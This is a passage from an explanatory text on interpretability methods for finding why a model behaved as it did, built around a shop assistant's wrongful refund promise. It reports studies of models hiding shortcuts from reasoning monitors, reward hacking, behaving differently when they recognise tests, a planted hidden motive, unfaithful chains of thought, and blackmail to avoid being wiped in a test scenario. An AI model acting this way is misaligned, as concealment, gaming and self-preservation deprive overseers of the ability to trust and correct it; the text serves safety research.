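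The team now judges methods by whether they help with a specific task, and it recommends trying the simplest ones first. Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction that represented "this is a test", then subtracted that direction while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers explained the suspicious drop without a graph, and features from sparse autoencoders did not work better.

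One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that demanding results within about ten years drives researchers away from fundamental discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team wants some work on full reverse-engineering to continue, and calls it "one bet among several". But the simpler methods are the better choice for someone investigating an incident this month, because nobody can yet reverse-engineer a model as large as those companies deploy.

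### Comparing good and bad answers to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a more limited investigation. They take a prompt that sometimes gets a good answer and sometimes a bad one, and look for features that make the bad one more likely, without trying to trace every step to one answer. In van Fraassen's terms, this builds the contrast into the method. It would suit the shop, whose replays included both forbidden refunds and other replies.

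Removing each of about two million features in turn would take too long, so they estimate the effect of removal:

effect of a feature ≈ − gradient × (its value on this prompt − its average value)

The gradient is of the model's error on the given answer, so a positive score means that removing the feature would make that answer less likely. They subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one and average over many pairs. This score has the same weakness as other gradient scores when the output has levelled off, so they use it only to choose 100 candidate features. They then raise or lower each one while the model writes new answers, which GPT-5 grades.

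They tried this on two models. One had learned to give false health information and had become misaligned more broadly, and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the first and 148 for the second. To their surprise, the same feature ranked first for both. It was most active on heated political writing, and the words most closely tied to it included "outrage" and "screaming". Turning it up in a well-behaved model increased misaligned answers by 53% and unwarranted agreement by 40%, more than any other candidate.

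That gives engineers something to monitor or suppress, but a feature that can cause a behaviour isn't necessarily the one that usually does. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 on sentences like the one about Mary and John, and found 15 features that each responded strongly to one name. Removing all 15 left the model correct on 98% of the test sentences. The most selective features tended to affect the answer less than the others. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features still responded to their names, but changing the features affected the answer much less. So a feature that the shop's engineers found by replaying one customer's message might also be active when the next customer asks for a refund in different words, yet have little effect on the reply.

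## Tools that translate activations into English

Researchers have to name and group the features in an attribution graph by hand. In May 2026 Anthropic published the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which skips this work by turning an activation into a few paragraphs of English. NLAs have led researchers to a fault in a model's training data. But an NLA is trained only to write text that helps a second model rebuild the activation, and text can do that even if much of it is false.

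### How an NLA learns to write

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the language model they want to study. One becomes the verbaliser. It receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and writes a few short paragraphs. The other becomes the reconstructor, which receives only those paragraphs and computes an activation from them. Training makes the average of this error as small as possible:

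error = |h − R(z)|²

Here h is the original activation, z is the verbaliser's text about it, and R(z) is the activation that the reconstructor computes from the text. The usual score compares this with the error from always guessing the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − (error ÷ error from guessing the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA has an error of 0.15, the variance explained is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

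This objective does not require readable English. To get it, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both copies on these guesses before the main training, then used a penalty to keep the verbaliser close to that style. In early runs without this initial training, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text even as their reconstruction scores rose.

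In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break, before Opus had written anything, included these two passages:

- "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit"
- "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer."

The first was a good prediction, since Opus wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second looks like a quotation from the prompt, but the prompt contains nothing like it.

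Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the "rabbit" in the description affected Opus's rhyme by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to Opus's activation at the line break. When they scaled up the difference enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", although the method worked only about half the time.

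### What NLAs have helped to find

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

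In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because features for "ends in 91" from before the tool call influenced the answer more than features for the tool's "92".

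Anthropic also tested NLAs with an auditing game, in which one AI system investigates another that researchers have trained to have a hidden motive. The target, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, put chocolate into recipes and had dozens of other odd habits. It had learned from invented documents that reward models, which score answers during training, favour such behaviour. The auditor won if it found this common cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without access to the training data won only 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA, compared with less than 3% with other tools. NLAs trained on a later layer produced descriptions of some of the odd habits, but none that mentioned reward models.

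NLAs may also show when a model has recognised a test but not said so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any token referred to a test. By this measure, Opus was aware in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where it never mentioned being tested, on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1% of real conversations. Measured awareness rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they steered them away from it. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

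These checks show that something in the activations tracks the difference between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that it need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that merely represented an artificial-looking prompt would respond to the same changes in the same way. The measure can also miss awareness. In a blackmail test, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the measure sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long.

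Other researchers have found that the descriptions depend on what is in the activation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and gave the difference to an NLA, whose descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result. NLA descriptions of the invented part sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". Such phrases appeared for only about 1% of honest transcripts.

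### False claims about the input

The line about the white jacket is a confabulation, a confident statement with no basis in what it claims to describe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many of these, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained new NLAs for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported by the input. Not all of these are provably false, because the count includes claims that the input doesn't settle.

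One text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. The description was right that the text was about someone's real name, and the last two surnames resemble the correct one.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found more generally that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about specific names, quotations or details, and that most false claims were at least related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. They therefore advise reading the descriptions for themes and repeated claims. But they could measure accuracy only for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the transcript. Nobody knows whether these patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

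The warm start also has a lasting effect on what the verbaliser writes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers warm-started an NLA on implausible descriptions. After training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal NLA, but about a tenth as many of its claims were plausible. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that a description is true.

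### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this problem follows from the training objective. Suppose a description lists words that set off an activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then explains that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list identifies the activation and may be all the reconstructor needs. The explanation describes what the activation does. Replacing it with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

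A code word makes the point more sharply. Suppose the refund assistant's activation is (1, 0) just before it refuses a refund and (0, 1) just before it promises one. Two NLAs describe these states:

| Activation | First NLA writes | Second NLA writes | Both reconstructors return |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before a refusal | "about to refuse" | "about to promise" | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1), before a promise | "about to promise" | "about to refuse" | (0, 1) |

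The second reconstructor has learned to decode "promise" as a refusal, so both NLAs get a perfect score. An engineer who read the second NLA's descriptions would be wrong every time. If it had used "heron" and "teapot" instead, the engineer would at least have noticed something odd. Denamganaï proves more generally that if a verbaliser relabels its descriptions consistently and the reconstructor undoes the relabelling, no reconstruction score changes.

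Such codes can arise without anyone intending them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes, where the correct description of every activation was known. In all five standard runs, the reconstructor came to rely on some false wording. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of that wording, which suggests the wording was a private code.

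Private codes seem to be a smaller problem in the large NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording, though a swap like the one in the table might still work if the reconstructor treated synonyms alike. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in the NLA for Google's Gemma but not in the one for Qwen.

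A more common fault is that specific claims barely affect the reconstruction score. Dingeto took 1,517 claims from the released Qwen NLA, replaced each with a false alternative, and found that only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test is not very sensitive.

The edits to the descriptions are the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme, which would have been unlikely if the words had no connection to what the activation does. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words can point to a state that affects the output. But they note that the researchers learned this by steering Opus and watching what it wrote, and could not have learned it from the reconstruction score. For a hidden goal in a real model, there may be no known answer to check the description against.

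Denamganaï tested how much a reader can learn from the descriptions. Language models and other automatic readers had to pick the true account of a conversation from a list. They did fairly well when the false accounts described other conversations. In a harder test, the false accounts changed only a detail or two, such as "trademark" to "copyright". There, a language model reading the NLA's text closed only 12% (for Qwen) and about 25% (for Gemma) of the gap between uninformed guessing and a perfect score. With the transcript, it closed 92% to 100%.

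The transcript doesn't show whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, so Denamganaï tested that too. Simple classifiers trained on the activations could detect the hint's effect, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint. This is similar to the shop's question about the customer's remark. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related result from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs did not improve on the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind, although Denamganaï's classifiers did find some.

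### Repairs

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single answer. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description is "horizontal". This rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is the centre, which is also the average of all four. The reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before, so the verbaliser earns no reward for a true and useful word.

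Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit a description. The reconstructor receives the text and a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, and the verbaliser earns a reward when its text helps to remove the noise. If the blurred copy lies midway between up and right, "horizontal" settles the matter. These are the shares of claims that the input contradicted or did not support:

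| Model | Standard NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81% | 73% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the input. Most claims still lacked support, and Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the improvement.

Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola, while the new one produced "likely university setting". Using the reward only for a short final phase made claims more accurate with less vagueness. But the judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it couldn't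 check them, so this method does not directly improve the claims that an investigator most needs to trust.

Dingeto changed the model under study instead of the NLA, by training the model so that small classifiers could read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial scenes, new NLAs then described those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44% of the words that the NLA reported as being in the text were there, compared with 6% without the extra training. A separate classifier was more reliable than the NLA's prose, ranking true claims above false ones 96% of the time.

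This method covers only facts that someone chose in advance, and developers have to build it into the model's training. It also shows which facts a model stores, but the model may not use them. When Dingeto altered the stored facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

### One reading of the refund

Suppose the shop's engineers run an NLA on the activation just before the word "eligible" and get a description of an upset customer, an unused jacket and a reply that is becoming generous. They can reasonably infer that the activation contains something about the complaint, especially if the theme recurs at nearby tokens, but not that the unused jacket caused the promise. If the description doesn't mention the 30-day rule, that isn't evidence that the model overlooked it, because Denamganaï's descriptions left out hints that had changed the answer.

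Agreement with a second tool supports a claim only to the extent that the tool tests the same claim in a different way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA descriptions agreed well with sparse features, even though many of the descriptions' details were false. Features tend to represent broad concepts, so this agreement supports the theme of a description but is weak evidence for its details. Both tools also read the same activations, and neither shows by itself that the model used the information found there. The attribution graph for 491 was stronger evidence because it estimated what had influenced the answer. The training data behind the Russian replies was stronger still because the researchers found it outside the model.

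The engineers already have stronger evidence from their replays without the remark about the bag. The refund rate changed, which showed that the remark mattered, whether or not the NLA's explanation of why is right. If the rate had stayed the same, they should have dropped that explanation, however often the unused jacket appeared in the descriptions.

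## What the model says about its reasons, and how reruns test it

The shop's engineers could also ask the assistant why it promised the refund. Its answer would probably sound convincing, but it would write that answer token by token, like any other reply, and nothing guarantees that the answer would match whatever produced the promise. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1 when its features had added the numbers another way. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) planted sentences in models' private reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The sentences affected what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this.

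A chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards, because the chain of thought can influence the answer. If the assistant's reasoning contains "the jacket is unworn, so an exception seems fair", the engineers have a possible cause. But the reasoning may omit factors that affected the answer or include some that had no effect.

### Planting a hint

The standard test for omissions dates from 2023. Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, the models' answers shifted towards the suggestion, but their chains of thought never mentioned it. Later versions of the test follow these steps:

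1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. The hints included an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, a fake answer key in the question's metadata, and code from the grading program. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be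 longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking chain was not evidence that the model had given all its reasons.

These rates were low, but models without training in reasoning had done worse. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, marked the right answers to some easy example questions with a black square, then put the same square beside a possibly wrong answer to the real question. When the square changed a model's answer, the best model without such training mentioned the square 3% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for three reasoning models.

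Young repeated the six-hint design on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Across 498 questions, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. Young classified the reasoning automatically in two ways, with Claude Sonnet 4 and with a keyword search that passed unclear cases to three other models.

| Model | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Judged by keywords and three models |
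|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in Young's study. Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser criterion for acknowledging them, and possible updates to the model. Qwen's score depends even more on the judge. Faithfulness rates therefore depend on the test as well as the model, and should be compared only within one test. Some answer switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, because Young ran each question without a hint only once, and hosted models can change their answers between identical runs even at temperature zero.

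How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint depended heavily on the kind of hint. The rate was 79% for stolen answer keys, 54% for a professor's opinion, and 36% for the model's own supposed earlier answer. A customer's remark that a jacket never left its bag is closer to social pressure than to a stolen answer key, so the assistant's reasoning might well leave it out.

By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87% of cases, but in the final answer in only about 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A shop that stores only its assistant's replies would lose most of these acknowledgements.

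### Information that arrives through a tool

The shop's assistant looks up each order, and the order record might contain a note such as "loyal customer, 40 purchases". Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of information in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models contested questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with evidence of what the user would like to hear. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The same wording appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call.

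In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer less often when the evidence came through the tool. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Gema and colleagues also calculate how often a model follows the preference silently:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

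If half of the answers follow the preference, and the reasoning records the decision in 60% of those, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points.

This test is stricter than checking whether the reasoning mentions the preference, because reasoning that mentions it but never records a decision to act on it counts as silent. The absolute rates depended on which model judged the transcripts, but both judges found the same overall pattern.

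### Reasoning that doesn't lead to the answer

In the hint tests, the reasoning leaves out a cause but may still read like a complete argument for the answer. Sometimes the answer does not even follow from the reasoning. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count identical items, such as a long row of the letter "a" separated by commas. They retrieved stored reasoning from 117 model configurations and classified it with help from a language model. Of 697 wrong answers, 434 did not follow from the visible reasoning.

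Some of these traces described a method without doing any arithmetic, and others broke off or contradicted the answer. In still others, a number appeared before any counting, and every later "check" gave the same number. One model, shown 37 items, wrote that multiple checks had confirmed 36, but its reasoning contained no counting.

Correct answers also did not always follow from the model's written work. Dai and Fan looked at 80 correct answers for rows longer than the model could usually count, and 30 of them came without an actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was the correct answer.

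The figure of 434 in 697 shouldn't be applied to refunds. Identical items are unusually hard to reason about in writing, because a note such as "that makes 40" can't be tied to a particular "a". Some providers also return only a summary of the reasoning, which may leave out work the model wrote down.

Other studies have checked whether the reasoning behind correct answers is valid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model solved school-level arithmetic problems of increasing depth. Its reasoning was invalid for 0.5% of its correct answers at a depth of 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 correct answers whose reasoning contained an error. The error undermined the argument for the answer in only two of them. The other errors were mostly side remarks, slips that made no difference, or mistakes that the model later repaired or abandoned.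 Invalid reasoning can still be faithful, since a model can reach an answer through exactly the mistake it wrote down, which would be the best case for an investigator.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning by accident

Training can lead a model to disclose less in its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

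Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

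Anyone who tracked only the wording would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty stopped the model from mentioning them in the first run. The first run was small and not part of any released model. Dragan and Popa give it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

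Avoiding that one mistake may not be enough. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* trained open models with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. The models learned to cheat on their tasks while their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve them.

### Where written reasoning does real work

After the faulty training at Google, the model still openly discussed almost two-thirds of its shortcuts. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI study, used a frontier model's chain of thought to detect that the model was cheating on a coding task. An incomplete chain of thought can still show an investigator something nobody had thought to look for.

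A model's written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it. A model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, so a long calculation has to pass through the text. Dai and Fan showed this with tasks whose intermediate results are easy to write down. One model lost count after 89 identical items but could follow a chain of about 300 links of the form "this word points to that word". When models had to track objects through a series of swaps, 12 of 13 could handle more swaps with reasoning switched on, typically 4.6 times as many.

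They also replaced some of the activations inside one model, Gemma 4 26B, with those from a different series of swaps. This moved its immediate answers towards the other series. When the model reasoned in writing first, it went back over the text and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases. On a task like this, a wrong step in the written reasoning is probably a real cause of a wrong answer.

The refund task is different because comparing 45 days with 30 takes so little computation that the model can do it without writing anything down. The assistant's written reasoning may therefore have had little influence on its decision.

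The range of such tasks is growing. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) note that OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, and that the model can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. Google says Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still finds its reasoning readable and informative. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five measures, including how readable and how faithful the reasoning is. Between them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported all five, but no single company has. A shop that rents a model also needs access to the raw reasoning, and developers may be reluctant to share it because competitors could train their own models on it.

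### Rerunning from one sentence

A hint test can show that the reasoning left something out. Engineers can use resampling to test whether a sentence in the reasoning made a difference. They remove or change one thing at a chosen point in the transcript, have the model write many continuations from there, and count the outcomes. They then do the same without the change and compare the rates.

Suppose the shop's assistant reasons before it replies, and one sentence reads "the jacket is unworn, so an exception seems fair". The engineers keep everything up to and including that sentence and let the model continue 25 times. It promises a refund in 15 of the runs, or 60%. They then delete the sentence, let the model continue from the same point another 25 times, and get 8 refunds, or 32%. The difference is 28 percentage points. For rates p₁ and p₂ from n runs each, the usual 95% margin of error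 is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Here that is 1.96 × √(0.0096 + 0.0087), or about 27 points, so the sentence might raise the refund rate by anywhere from 1 to 55 points. The formula is only approximate for so few runs. Fisher's exact test gives a 9% chance of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the sentence had no effect. The engineers have a promising lead but shouldn't yet report the sentence as the cause.

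More runs reduce the margin of error slowly, because it shrinks with the square root of their number. With 100 runs per condition and the same rates, the margin would be 13 points, and the effect would be clear. Small samples are even less useful for ruling out a behavior. If none of 25 runs produces a refund, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, which would mean many refunds at a busy shop. And if the engineers test 20 sentences that have no effect, they should expect about one to pass a 5% significance test by chance.

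### Stated reasons in a blackmail test

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used resampling to test whether the reasons a model gives for an action cause it. In the fictional scenario it used, which Anthropic researchers designed, an AI system that handles a company's email learns that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." A reader would naturally conclude that the model blackmailed him to save itself.

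For each of four open-weight models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail. They then resampled 100 continuations from each sentence. One difficulty was that models often repeat themselves. If the engineers at the shop delete the sentence about the unworn jacket, the model may write it again two sentences later, and the comparison will show little effect even if the idea is decisive. Macar and colleagues therefore kept removing an idea whenever it came back, and counted how many removals it took before it stayed away. To measure its effect, they used only continuations in which it never reappeared:

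effect = Σ p′(outcome) × ln( p′(outcome) ÷ p(outcome) )

Here p is the probability of each outcome with the idea present, p′ is the probability with it absent, and the sum covers outcomes from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. An effect of zero means that the probabilities are the same with and without the idea.

Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to get rid of, typically taking one to four removals, and their effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If the only outcomes were blackmail or no blackmail, an effect of that size would be like the blackmail rate moving from 50% to 52% or 54%. Sentences that laid out a plan, such as emailing the executive about his affair, had larger effects. In these models, the talk of survival seems to have been mostly a justification that accompanied the decision.

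Macar and colleagues don't claim to have shown that self-preservation plays no part. A model could represent such a goal in its activations without writing it down, and resampling sentences would miss it. They also tested only one scenario. But their result is a good reason not to treat a model's stated reason as a cause until someone has removed that sentence, rerun the model, and counted how often the outcome changes.

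### Why hand-written edits do little

Engineers might add a sentence instead of deleting one. For example, they might insert "Wait, the policy says 30 days" and see whether the refunds stop. Macar and colleagues tried this with sentences meant to discourage blackmail by raising doubts, ethical concerns or other options. They wrote some themselves and copied others from different models or from other runs of the same model. Most of the additions had almost no effect.

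The researchers then had the model continue from the same point many times and picked out continuations that happened to express the same idea as the hand-written sentences. The model's own sentences fitted what came before and had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. Models more often ignored the hand-written sentences or quickly overrode them. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the hand-written sentences had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of the model's own.

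A failed hand-written edit is therefore weak evidence that an idea doesn't matter. The shop's engineers would do better to generate a few hundred continuations, find the ones in which the assistant itself brings up the 30-day limit, and continue from those.

### Hints that act gradually

Macar and colleagues also examined chains of thought that don't mention a hint the model was given. The model might have decided on the hinted answer immediately and then invented an argument for it, or the hint might have influenced many small choices in its reasoning.

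The researchers used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 40 questions on which a hint, given as a professor's opinion, raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they took one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of that chain, and sampled 100 continuations. Then they did the same with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

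The hinted answer became more common as the transplanted portion grew, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The model finished the argument without seeing the hint, so the bias must have been in the transplanted sentences. It was subtle enough that the model did not immediately reject them. The model also wrote "Wait", which often precedes a correction, 30% less frequently when the hint was in the prompt.

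Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. There may be no single false sentence for an investigator to find. If the customer's tone nudged the assistant towards generosity, each step of its reasoning might still be defensible on its own.

The nudges can still be measured. In another test, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates whose résumés were identical except for names that suggested different ethnicities and genders. Such biases almost never appear openly in a chain of thought, but the names changed how often particular points about the candidate came up in the reasoning. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men, though the statistical link was clear for only five of the eight résumés.

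### Two prompts and one fixed reply

Resampled replies differ in wording, so it is hard to see where in a reply a change to the prompt took effect. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals* by keeping the reply fixed. They run the same text through the model under two versions of the prompt and compare the next-token probabilities at every position. In the refund example, the engineers would find that after "You are", the probability of "eligible" is 24% with the customer's remark and 5% without it. They can read both numbers directly from the model, so neither has sampling error.

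Im and colleagues studied two small models that judged whether the writer of a personal story had behaved badly. Adding a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5% and Gemma's from 76.2% to 72.6%. The researchers used a keyword-assisted search to check 500 responses from each model. They found that the reasoning acknowledged the suggestion in 113 of DeepSeek's responses and 4 of Gemma's, though the search may have missed some.

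To find out how the suggestion worked, they trained an add-on that edits the model's activations to reproduce the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. They used Integrated Gradients to score the edits and choose which to examine, then checked the scores by deleting edits one at a time. Finally, they swapped activations in the original model. Much of the suggestion's influence passed through the words of the question itself and through filler such as line breaks and indentation, where a reader would not think to look. In one story about a complaint over a delayed flight, removing the suggestion's influence made Gemma more likely to criticise the flight attendants' "behavior" than their "service".

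The add-on reproduced only about half of the suggestion's effect in DeepSeek, so this account of the mechanism is incomplete. The fixed reply is also a limitation, because if the remark had changed the assistant's first sentence, everything after it might have changed too, and only resampling would show that.

### From many runs back to one

Reruns are easiest to interpret when the model gets the same input as it did the first time. With an agent, even a saved copy of its surroundings may not be enough to ensure this. For example, an assistant might look up one order in the original conversation but also request the customer's purchase history in a rerun. The log doesn't contain that history, so the engineers have to query a live database that may have changed, or make up a result. Either way, they are testing the model in conditions that only partly reproduce the original ones.

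The method also requires many runs. Macar and colleagues call the amount of computing this takes their method's main limitation, and consider it better suited to analysis after the fact than to live monitoring.

Even a perfect set of reruns only measures how often the assistant promises a refund, and the shop's complaint is about one reply. In the earlier replays, the assistant promised a refund in 24% of runs with the customer's remark and 5% without it. So out of 100 customers who make the remark, about 24 are promised a refund, and at most 5 of them would have been promised one anyway. The remark therefore made the difference for at least 19 of the 24. That gives at least a 79% chance that it made the difference for the customer who complained, but more replays won't show whether that customer was one of the rest.

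## Incidents whose cause was found by ordinary means

Companies that run language models usually investigate a change across many replies, not a single reply. Several have found the cause by working out what had changed in the system and changing it back, without examining the model's activations. Engineers used this method before language models existed. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter from Google's handbook for the engineers who keep its services running, recommends recent changes as a place to start, because a working system tends to keep working until something disturbs it, such as a new configuration or a different kind of traffic.

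### Three bugs in the software around Claude

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that its answers had got worse. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. It had identified the causes by September 12, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three causes, all in the software that serves the model.

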